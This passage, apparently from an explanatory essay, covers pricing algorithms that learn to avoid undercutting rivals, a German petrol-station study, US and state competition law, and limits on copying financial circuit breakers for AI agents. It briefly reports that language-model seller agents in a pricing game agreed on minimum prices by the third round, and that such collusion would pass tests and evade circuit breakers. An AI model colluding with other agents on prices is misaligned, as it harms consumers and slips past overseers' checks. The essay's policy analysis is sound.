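|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | No clear change |
| Two stations, one of which adopted | No clear change |
| Two stations, both of which adopted | Rose by 28 percent |

The increase appeared only when two programs competed with each other, and it took about a year to develop. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the programs gradually learned not to undercut one another. If the software had just helped stations to predict demand or cut waste, a station without rivals should have gained as well.

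A circuit breaker would not have detected the increase in margins. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.35, a 28 percent higher margin adds about 2.2 cents, or 1.7 percent of the price, spread over a year. The American price bands react to moves of 5 percent in five minutes. Each program would also pass a conformance test, because it would set valid prices and respond correctly to its rival.

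A joint test of the petrol stations' software might reveal collusion, but it would have to simulate a year of learning. Agents built on language models may collude sooner. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game agreed on minimum prices by the third round, so a pre-release test too short to catch collusion in the petrol stations' software could still catch some between these agents.

### The law on pricing algorithms

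Competition law clearly covers people who agree to fix prices and use software to do it. In 2015 an American who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to doing this. But American and European law both generally require some kind of agreement or contact between rivals. A firm may lawfully watch a competitor's public prices and decide by itself not to undercut them. If two programs learn to do the same, prices may be high without any agreement.

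Recent cases have mostly concerned rivals that use the same software. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and accused it of combining competing landlords' private data to push rents up. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and would require any such data used to train its models to be at least a year old.

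A federal appeals court had ruled the other way that August in a case about Las Vegas hotels. It held that hotels don't break the law just by using the same pricing software, if the software doesn't share their confidential information and they are free to ignore its price recommendations.

Some states have passed stricter laws. New York's, which took effect in December 2025, bans landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords and recommends prices. California's, which took effect in January 2026, forbids businesses in general to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or to force others to accept the prices it recommends. It also makes such cases easier to bring to court.

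These measures deal with a shared program or shared data. They would do much less about two petrol stations whose separate programs each read the other's public prices. AI agents are harder to classify, because two shops may write their own instructions for agents that run on the same underlying model. California's law might apply to the shops only if that model counts as a shared pricing algorithm.

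A regulator could act on the effects of pricing software without deciding whether firms had agreed on prices. It could compare prices in towns where both rivals use pricing agents with prices in towns where only one does, as in the German study, and restrict the software where the gap was large. But it would need to know which firms used which software. A duty to disclose pricing software would be much cheaper than approving every program, and it would have made the German study's findings more certain.

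### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Trading programs and AI agents fail in similar ways. In the 2010 flash crash, as with the Amazon booksellers, programs that followed sensible rules formed a feedback loop that no single owner could see. Agents and trading programs can also do harm faster than people can respond, so automatic limits like those in finance would suit agents' spending and messages too.

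The surroundings are very different, however.

| | Share markets | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where they meet | A limited number of known trading venues | Any website, inbox or shared file |
| Who takes part | Members that the venue has identified | Often strangers |
| What to measure | The price and number of shares | Many kinds of outcome, some with no number |
| Who can stop everything | The exchange or its regulator | Usually nobody |
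| Whether harm can be undone | The exchange can cancel trades | A leaked secret can't be recalled |

An online car marketplace is close to the middle column because its operator knows its members, records their prices and can suspend trading. Price bands and order limits could work there with few changes. A group of agents emailing each other on behalf of different companies fits the right-hand column in every row, and an exchange's rules would be of very little use there.

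Even on a marketplace, setting a threshold would be harder than on an exchange. Every share in a company is the same, so a 5 percent price move in five minutes is easy to recognise, but two used cars of the same model can differ in price by a third for good reasons. An operator would have to compare average prices across hundreds of sales, so detecting an unusual move might take days rather than the seconds it can take on an exchange.

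Stopping an AI agent may also do more harm than halting trading. An investor who can't sell for five minutes usually loses little, and exchanges already close every night. But there may be no safe time to stop the water company's purchasing agent, or one that moves patients' records between hospitals. A regulator that wanted to copy the circuit breaker would first have to require the owners of such agents to keep a person or a simpler program ready to take over.
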